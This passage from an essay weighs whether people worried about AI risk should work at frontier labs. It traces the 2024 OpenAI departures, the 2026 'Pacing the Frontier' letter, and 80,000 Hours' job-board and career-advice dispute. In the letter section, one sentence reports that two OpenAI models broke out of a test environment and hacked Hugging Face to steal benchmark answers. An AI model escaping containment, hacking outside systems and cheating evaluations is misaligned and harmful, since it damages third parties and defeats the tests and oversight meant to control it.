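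Wiblin also argued for neutrality on the grounds that safety researchers learn more as models get closer to the dangerous kind. Mowshowitz joked that people cannot claim both that progress must wait for better models and that they are already making good progress. But both claims can be true if researchers learn more from each generation of models than from the last. It is harder to say whether they will have enough time to use what they learn before the next generation arrives.

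### The resignations of 2024

Within months of the interview, events at OpenAI seemed to support Mowshowitz's pessimism about influence. Chughtai recalls that many safety-focused employees, some extremely senior, left in spring 2024 because, despite pushing from inside, they had lost confidence that the leadership would prioritize safety enough. They included the Superalignment team's leaders, Jan Leike and Sutskever, who was also the chief scientist and had sat on the board. If people in those positions could not persuade the leadership, a new engineer has little reason to expect to succeed.

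However, nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without them. It might never have set up a Superalignment team or promised it computing power, and it might have released some models with less testing. Their departure also drew public attention to the company, which may have had an effect. The most prominent of them kept working inside AI companies. Leike moved to Anthropic, Sutskever to Safe Superintelligence, and John Schulman, who left that summer, is at Thinking Machines.

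Some evidence also supports Wiblin's suspicion that employees who object suffer for it. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* covered a 2024 open letter in which thirteen former employees accused AI companies of retaliating against people who speak up. In October 2026, three researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed alleged that the company had retaliated against them, according to dpa-AFX's *Former OpenAI Researchers Claim They Were Fired After Raising AI Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI had given a different explanation for the dismissals.

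### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August. The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that, a week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a benchmark.

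This open letter is the best evidence so far for Wiblin's side. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so some people at the top of the labs still worry about AI. Some signatories work on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities, rather than on safety. Outsiders had warned of the same danger for years, but the signatories drew attention because they build the systems. Mowshowitz called it the most important open letter in years and urged lab employees who had not signed to consider doing so. He also wrote that AI employees will probably lose their leverage over time. By praising the letter, he concedes that insiders have influence worth using, though he can consistently want current employees to use it without wanting new people to join. If every worried person had followed his 2024 advice, fewer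 of the signatures would have come from capabilities teams.

The letter is much weaker evidence that staff can change their own company's course. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios. The signatories were pushing the government, not a reluctant management. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) quotes former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, who objected that the signatories "could just stop". Sinofsky is making Mowshowitz's charge of hypocrisy, but against chief executives. The article also notes that Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival labs for their talk of "doom" on the day his own chief scientist signed.

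By the counts Mowshowitz quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed the new letter by the first evening, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. In 2023, about 90% of OpenAI's staff had signed the letter supporting Altman. The low figures may understate concern, because the staff totals cover every department and many people may not have heard of the new letter in time. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the list, shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names. Some may have feared the reaction at work, although both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly backed the request.

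Value drift is even harder to measure this way, because the list contains people who are worried now, and nobody has a list of those who joined worried and later stopped worrying. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed, remarked that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wishes they were harder. His worry has evidently grown on the job, but the remark doesn't show whether it has changed his work.

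Lawmakers have since taken up the idea. In September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the labs to work together on pacing frontier development (New York State Assembly, 2026). They mentioned alarming behaviour by AI models, which may have influenced them more than the signatures did. At OpenAI, too, an accident may have mattered more than internal argument. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, which years of argument apparently had not done.

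### Later arguments for joining and for staying away

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, in late 2025 after almost seven years. He went to Anthropic to help write Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the company wants its model to behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building AI far beyond human ability. He still took the job because he thought it might be where he could help most. He considers Anthropic probably good for the world on balance, but doesn't think the decision depends on that. He thinks a person can do good at a harmful company if their own work counteracts the harm, although he grants that an employee should by default expect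 to strengthen whatever the company does.

Carlsmith's case for influence is more specific than the one Wiblin presented, because he planned to do a particular safety job rather than win over colleagues informally. He also listed useful things that a lab is well placed to do, such as publishing evidence of dangerous behaviour and supporting regulation, but was wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing them at a crippling commercial cost. Mowshowitz had allowed for safety roles, and for Anthropic in particular, so Carlsmith's move is compatible with the 2024 advice.

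Carlsmith took value drift seriously. He had published his main views before joining, planned to keep talking to people who disagree with the company, and arranged to need its approval only for writing about his work there. He also intended to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave. But he would not promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', since his colleagues might turn out to be right. A commenter on his essay put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000. Another reader thought the essay fully justified not working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith should campaign for an international treaty instead. A third replied that Carlsmith weighed the objections differently. Carlsmith signed "Pacing the Frontier" eight months after starting, so at that point he still publicly supported the option of slowing down.

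Employees may also have influence without changing a company's course. Shlegeris (2025) argues in *Ten people on the inside* that even ten worried employees with little budget or authority could gather evidence of danger, do alignment research and put in place safety measures that burden the company so little that it does not reverse them.

Some safety advocates are stricter than Mowshowitz and advise every software engineer who asks them against working at a frontier lab, even on safety. They argue that most safety research at the labs either improves products or gives the labs an excuse to keep scaling up their models. Training models on human feedback, for instance, began as alignment research and made chatbots marketable. They also think people have already tried to steer the labs from inside, especially at OpenAI, and lost to commercial pressure. They recommend policy work or independent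 research instead.

This advice depends on a pessimistic estimate of what the labs can achieve. Its critics argue that if a lab had even a 20% chance of making a superhuman AI safe, a researcher who raised that chance very slightly would do enormous good. Its advocates think the chance is much lower, and that any gain has to outweigh the time lost to faster progress. The critics add that, even at lower odds, outside alignment research achieves little unless someone at the lab building the system understands the research and has the standing to get it used.

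## The job board dispute and the rewriting of the advice

Mowshowitz criticised 80,000 Hours' job board three months after the episode came out, though he had not mentioned it when he and Wiblin discussed lab jobs. In his newsletter *AI #72* (11 July 2024), he objected that 80,000 Hours still listed OpenAI jobs without warning applicants about the company's safety record, its broken promises or its treatment of employees. He called this "a severe missing stair problem", meaning a hazard that insiders know to avoid but newcomers don't. On the podcast he had approved of safety jobs for people who first check that a lab's safety work is genuine. They are more likely to skip that check if the listing has no warning.

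### The first complaints

Other people had been arguing about the listings for more than a year. In May 2023 Remmelt, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, emailed 80,000 Hours' staff about the OpenAI and Anthropic jobs on the board. Remmelt published the email in February 2024 in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*. The jobs included IT support at OpenAI and, at Anthropic, a product manager and a "Prompt Engineer and Librarian". The board listed them under AI safety, and its slogan promised jobs handpicked to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems. Remmelt guessed that more than half of the board's readers knew little of the labs' history, and feared that the labs would point to their alignment staff to fend off stricter rules and attract more idealistic engineers.

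80,000 Hours removed one of the jobs, which by then looked more focused on capabilities than when staff first listed it. After Remmelt went public, Hilton replied that working at a lab could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason for listing such jobs. Conor Barnes, who runs the board, added that the lab listings had linked to the career review from June 2023 until staff accidentally deleted the links a few weeks before the complaint. Staff restored the links and removed the prompt engineering job.

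Hilton wrote this in the month Mowshowitz and Wiblin recorded their interview, so the board was then applying the career capital argument that Mowshowitz attacked. The position was also awkward for Hilton, because he had suspected in his own review that commercial roles at labs tended to do harm, and a product manager's job is to help the company sell its models.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

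In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had used departing employees' earned equity to pressure them into signing agreements not to criticise the company. The agreements also barred signatories from revealing that the agreements existed. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI stopped the practice after a public outcry.

The secrecy was a particular problem for anyone giving career advice. Former employees are among the few people who can tell an applicant what a company is like inside, and nobody could know which of them were free to speak. Seven OpenAI employees had left in 2021 to start Anthropic, partly over differences about safety. The lack of public criticism from people who left early had seemed mildly reassuring, but it was no longer good evidence about the company.

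### Raemon's post and Barnes's reply

In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, posted on 3 July 2024, Raemon (2024) called on the organisation to drop every OpenAI vacancy. Raemon cited the agreements, OpenAI's failure to give the Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, and former employees who did not trust OpenAI to handle AGI safely. Raemon also cited a statement by Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, that the board first learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

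Raemon thought someone might do good at OpenAI if they had an explicit plan for dealing with the company's culture and were firmly committed to their own aims, but that a public list of vacancies cannot select for such people. Raemon therefore did not object to 80,000 Hours' long articles on whether to work there, which at least help readers think the decision through.

Barnes answered within two hours, agreeing that OpenAI had been manipulative and no longer trusting it to put existential safety first, but said that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer. Since the news in May, staff had narrowed the OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. Barnes argued that good security at OpenAI helps the world even if the company is reckless, because its models would be more dangerous in more hands, and that safety researchers could still do important work there even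 without political power inside the company.

Barnes said the board had previously listed some jobs that were "more tangentially safety-related". Remmelt replied that this understated the old policy, since Hilton had defended listing non-safety jobs only five months earlier. Remmelt also noted that the board still listed 33 jobs at Anthropic.

Raemon then asked how 80,000 Hours would notice safetywashing, the presentation of ordinary product or capabilities work as safety work. In its advertisement for an alignment researcher, one of the listed jobs, OpenAI sought people who wanted to keep powerful AI under human control, but also people who wanted to push the frontier of what language models can do. Raemon thought it 60% likely that this was really a capabilities job. Barnes preferred to judge the team, and was content with OpenAI's Alignment Science team and with Preparedness, which tracks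 catastrophic risks from new models. Barnes was less sure of Safety Systems, where safety work might blend into product work, and would reconsider a team that published no relevant safety research within about a year or weakened its stated goal.

These tests are valid but slow. The Superalignment team lasted about ten months, so a year's wait would have been too long to warn anyone who joined it. Publications also show what a team has done, but they are little guide to whether the company will keep supporting it. Under the LessWrong copy of *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, one commenter pointed to recent OpenAI papers that were plainly safety research, and said that people hired for such work had basically not ended up on other work against their will. Another had heard of OpenAI staff being heavily pressured to make their safety work useful for products. Both could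 be right, in which case the greater risk to an applicant is that a real safety job will gradually change.

### Who needs the listing

A forum member named Elizabeth made the best case for removing the listings, because her argument holds even if some OpenAI safety jobs are excellent. She asked who would do good work in such a job but find it only through the board. OpenAI is the most publicised AI company in the world, so someone who needs 80,000 Hours to tell them it is hiring is unlikely to be the researcher it needs. The listing is more likely to sway people who already know about the job and are hesitating, because it lends the job 80,000 Hours' good reputation. Elizabeth thought disclaimers might make this worse, since readers would assume that only an exceptional job could justify listing such a dangerous employer.

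She made an exception for security specialists, who might not think of applying to OpenAI. The argument also overlooks that a selective list can help researchers who know OpenAI well but don't know which of its many vacancies involve real safety work. But the list helps them only if 80,000 Hours can judge this better than they can, and Raemon doubted that it could.

Jeff Kaufman defended the board's principle of assessing jobs separately from employers, arguing that the right person can do a great deal of good in a job at a very harmful organisation. He thought the board should list a job if, on some plausible view of the world, it might be among the best options for the right person. But he largely accepted Elizabeth's point about OpenAI's safety jobs. The right people almost certainly knew about them already, so he saw little value in listing them, but also little harm.

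Kaufman and Elizabeth disagreed more sharply about the equity threats. She thought a job board should not host a company that had used its employees' earned pay as leverage against them. He replied that work can be useful even if the employer treats staff badly, and gave the example of an important but badly paid government post. Elizabeth answered that applicants know about low pay before they accept a job, whereas OpenAI had misled people about the terms. Her distinction is sound, but it supports a prominent warning more than removing the company from the board, because applicants who know about the threats can take them into account.

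### What readers take a listing to mean

Owen Cotton-Barratt thought that many readers would take any listing as an endorsement of the employer, because 80,000 Hours does in effect endorse many of the organisations on its board. He proposed one section for organisations that people can straightforwardly help and another, ideally without the 80,000 Hours name, for jobs that may be valuable even though the employer is questionable. He said he would be surprised if a survey found that fewer than 10% of users read a listing as an endorsement, but that such a result would move him towards the existing approach.

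No such survey appeared in the discussion. The nearest evidence was an informal Twitter poll by Yonatan Cale, another forum member, from before September 2023. Cale asked whether people knew that the board mixed high-impact jobs with jobs meant to build career capital, with no way to tell them apart. Of 140 respondents, 55% had not known and thought it mattered. The respondents were not a representative sample of job seekers, and the question concerned types of job rather than employers. Still, a majority had misunderstood the board despite explanations on the site. Cale considered the problem mostly solved in September 2023, after 80,000 Hours changed the board.

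Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, wanted 80,000 Hours to list the jobs it thought best, regardless of appearances, and to be blunt about the employers, as a rating agency should be. In his draft warning, he compared working at OpenAI to joining a large tobacco company in the hope of reducing the harm it does, and he advised against every OpenAI job outside safety and computer security. Mowshowitz had used tobacco on the podcast to condemn a career plan, but Habryka used it to describe the frame of mind in which a person might reasonably take the job.

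Cotton-Barratt worried that such public bluntness would turn minor quarrels into serious ones and make OpenAI hostile to anyone who came through the job board. He began his own version by admitting how uncertain the right response to AI is, but kept the tobacco comparison as a possibly better way to think about the job. By the end, the two men disagreed mainly about how harmful OpenAI was, and much less about whether applicants needed a warning.

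### The new warnings

When Raemon posted, the OpenAI listings carried a short description of a "leading" AI company, a link to the career review, and a remark that OpenAI was in the news over its safety work. Barnes admitted neglecting this text and changed it on 5 July. 80,000 Hours now told readers that it recommended specific positions and not necessarily others at the company, but the new text no longer mentioned the news stories. Mowshowitz's complaint six days later was therefore accurate, because the board's disclaimer contained nothing about OpenAI's conduct.

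Barnes revised the warning again on 8 August, describing OpenAI as a "frontier" company, as Raemon had suggested. 80,000 Hours now said it would "post" opportunities there rather than "recommend" them. For all three labs, the text linking to the review now referred to "concerns about doing harm" instead of the neutral "considerations". For OpenAI alone, Barnes added a note about concerns over its HR practices, with a link to a Washington Post article. Barnes attributed the changes to discussions inside 80,000 Hours and to some of the forum comments.

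Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, welcomed the update but thought it linked to the wrong story. The Post had covered clauses that discouraged staff from talking to regulators, but Nanda would sooner warn a friend that OpenAI had been willing to threaten millions of dollars of stock it had already paid to staff. The August text also left out the broken promise of computing power and the departures of safety staff, which readers could find only by following the link to the review.

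### The rewritten career review

80,000 Hours published its new career review on the forum on 30 August 2024. It had decided on the update in May, a month after releasing the episode, but it attributes the decision to events of the preceding year that had made it more concerned about working for these companies. The review covers Altman's dismissal and return, the Superalignment resignations and the non-disparagement agreements. It lists the episode only as suggested listening, so there is no good reason to think that Mowshowitz caused the rewrite.

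The overall verdict was still "it's complicated", but the advice on particular jobs became much stricter. In 2023 Hilton had asked readers to feel "awesome" about the company before taking only one kind of job, making the training of very large models more efficient. 80,000 Hours applied that test in 2024 to nearly every job without a direct safety purpose, including design, sales, HR and operations. It reasoned that the main effect of such jobs is to help the company succeed and so bring powerful AI closer. It also said it was "pretty reasonable" to avoid work that mainly speeds up AI while nobody knows how to make it safe, though it allowed exceptions.

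80,000 Hours also became more willing to compare companies. It explained its concerns about OpenAI, noted that Meta had not expressed similar worries about catastrophe, and reported that the monitoring project AI Lab Watch scored Anthropic highest on avoiding extreme risks. It gave more space to other employers, including government AI safety institutes, nonprofit research groups, and companies that build AI products without advancing the frontier.

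| Reason for joining, or type of job | Mowshowitz, early 2024 | 80,000 Hours, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Acceptable if the lab's safety work is genuine and will not end up as capabilities work | Among the highest-impact jobs for people who fit them |
| Capabilities work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind | Indefensible for anyone who shares his fears | Avoid unless the company seems an "awesome" force for good |
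| A position at Anthropic | Reasonable to consider, if ready to walk out | Same tests as elsewhere, with more favourable evidence about the company |
| Building career capital through harmful work | Get the experience elsewhere | Try hard to get it elsewhere, but no absolute ban |
| Changing the company's culture | Likely to change the employee instead | A possible bonus, but not a main reason to join |

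For most applicants, the two columns now lead to the same decision. Someone who fears AI as much as Mowshowitz does, and who has read 80,000 Hours' account of OpenAI, is unlikely to feel awesome about the company. The remaining disagreement is about how far to trust the applicant. One reader of the new review objected that people would accept every warning and still consider themselves exceptions, and proposed telling 95% of people who could get such a job not to take it. Mowshowitz had made much the same point on the podcast, but he too relied on personal judgement when it came to Anthropic.

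Another reader thought 80,000 Hours had neglected a possible benefit of cautious people taking capabilities jobs. Such people might build the same system more safely than whoever would otherwise have been hired, cooperate more with safety teams and raise concerns with the leadership. If that effect were large, the least careful lab would be the best one to join. The argument assumes that ordinary employees have enough freedom to do the work differently and that they stay cautious.

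### Safety work that also advances capabilities

The day after the new review appeared on the forum, Cale commented beneath it, quoting Mowshowitz's criticism from the podcast and noting Wiblin's reply that the matter was complicated. Cale added that much work by teams with "safety" or "alignment" in their names could reasonably count as capabilities work, and advised applicants to look at the actual project.

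Nanda replied that the right question was how much a project advances capabilities relative to safety, not whether it advances capabilities. He struggled to think of any useful safety work that did not advance capabilities at all. A model that does not deceive its users, for example, is safer but also more useful and profitable, and he thought it would be silly for everyone to avoid working on deception for that reason.

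Cale proposed keeping results private, especially from the frontier labs, much as Expert 3 had advised in 80,000 Hours' survey. Nanda thought this was unworkable because labs have to use safety research for it to matter, and researchers learn from seeing their methods in real products. He did not believe that a group working in secret could reveal a successful plan at the last minute.

If Nanda is right that almost all good safety work ends up as capabilities work to some degree, Mowshowitz's condition that it must not do so is workable only as a matter of proportion. But Nanda did not say what proportion would be good enough, or how an applicant could estimate it. People still disagree, for instance, about whether training models on human feedback did more good than harm. A lab can also describe almost any improvement in reliability as a gain for safety. Nanda works at a lab, so he knows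 this research first-hand but also has a stake in the answer.

### The board and the review in 2026

Barnes has since described a stricter policy than the one Hilton defended. In forum replies collected as *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*, Barnes told the critic Geoffrey Miller that the board does not post capabilities roles at frontier companies. It also would not list a harmful job in the hope that a well-meaning applicant would do less damage than someone else, an argument Barnes thought "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". This separates taking a harmful job from recommending one, which the podcast conversation treated as a single question. A person may know enough about their own character and plans to accept some harm now for a later benefit, but an adviser who knows nothing about the reader has much less reason to suggest it.

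Miller was not satisfied. He saw no serious reason to think that anyone can reliably align AI that far exceeds human ability, and concluded that all safety research at companies trying to build it is safetywashing. Changing which jobs the board listed could not answer this objection, because it applies equally to the most sincere safety team.

The warning about OpenAI has also become much stronger. In March 2026 the company's page on the board, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, showed 30 open roles, all in safety, policy or security. Beside them, 80,000 Hours expressed concern about OpenAI's safety record and said it does not recommend "almost any roles" there. It still listed some because OpenAI might create AGI within the next decade. The page now gives applicants the kind of safety warning that Mowshowitz had asked for.

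In its FAQ as of June 2026, 80,000 Hours repeated that it endorses the role, not the organisation. It also disclosed that staff normally spend less than a minute on each vacancy when the employer and type of job are familiar. That may be enough if they have already studied the team, as Barnes had in 2024, but it is too little to detect a misleading job description.

The board still includes jobs meant mainly to build career capital. Barnes has defended this, giving the examples of learning about policy at a think tank and gaining security experience at a cybersecurity organisation, and thinks the board's layout and explanations make misunderstanding unlikely. Both examples fit Mowshowitz's view that people should get their experience outside the frontier labs. Cale, however, added a note to the old criticism of the board on 20 August 2026, calling the board misleading again but giving no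 details.

The career review has changed less than the job board. In September 2026 it was still the August 2024 text with light edits, including a new paragraph on OpenAI's attempt to free its business from nonprofit control and links to the essays by Carlsmith and Shlegeris. It still listed the leading companies "as of summer 2024" and cited Yann LeCun's scepticism as an example of Meta's attitude, although Meta's chief scientist had signed "Pacing the Frontier" that July. An applicant who follows the link from an OpenAI vacancy to the review therefore finds older and milder advice than the warning they have just read.
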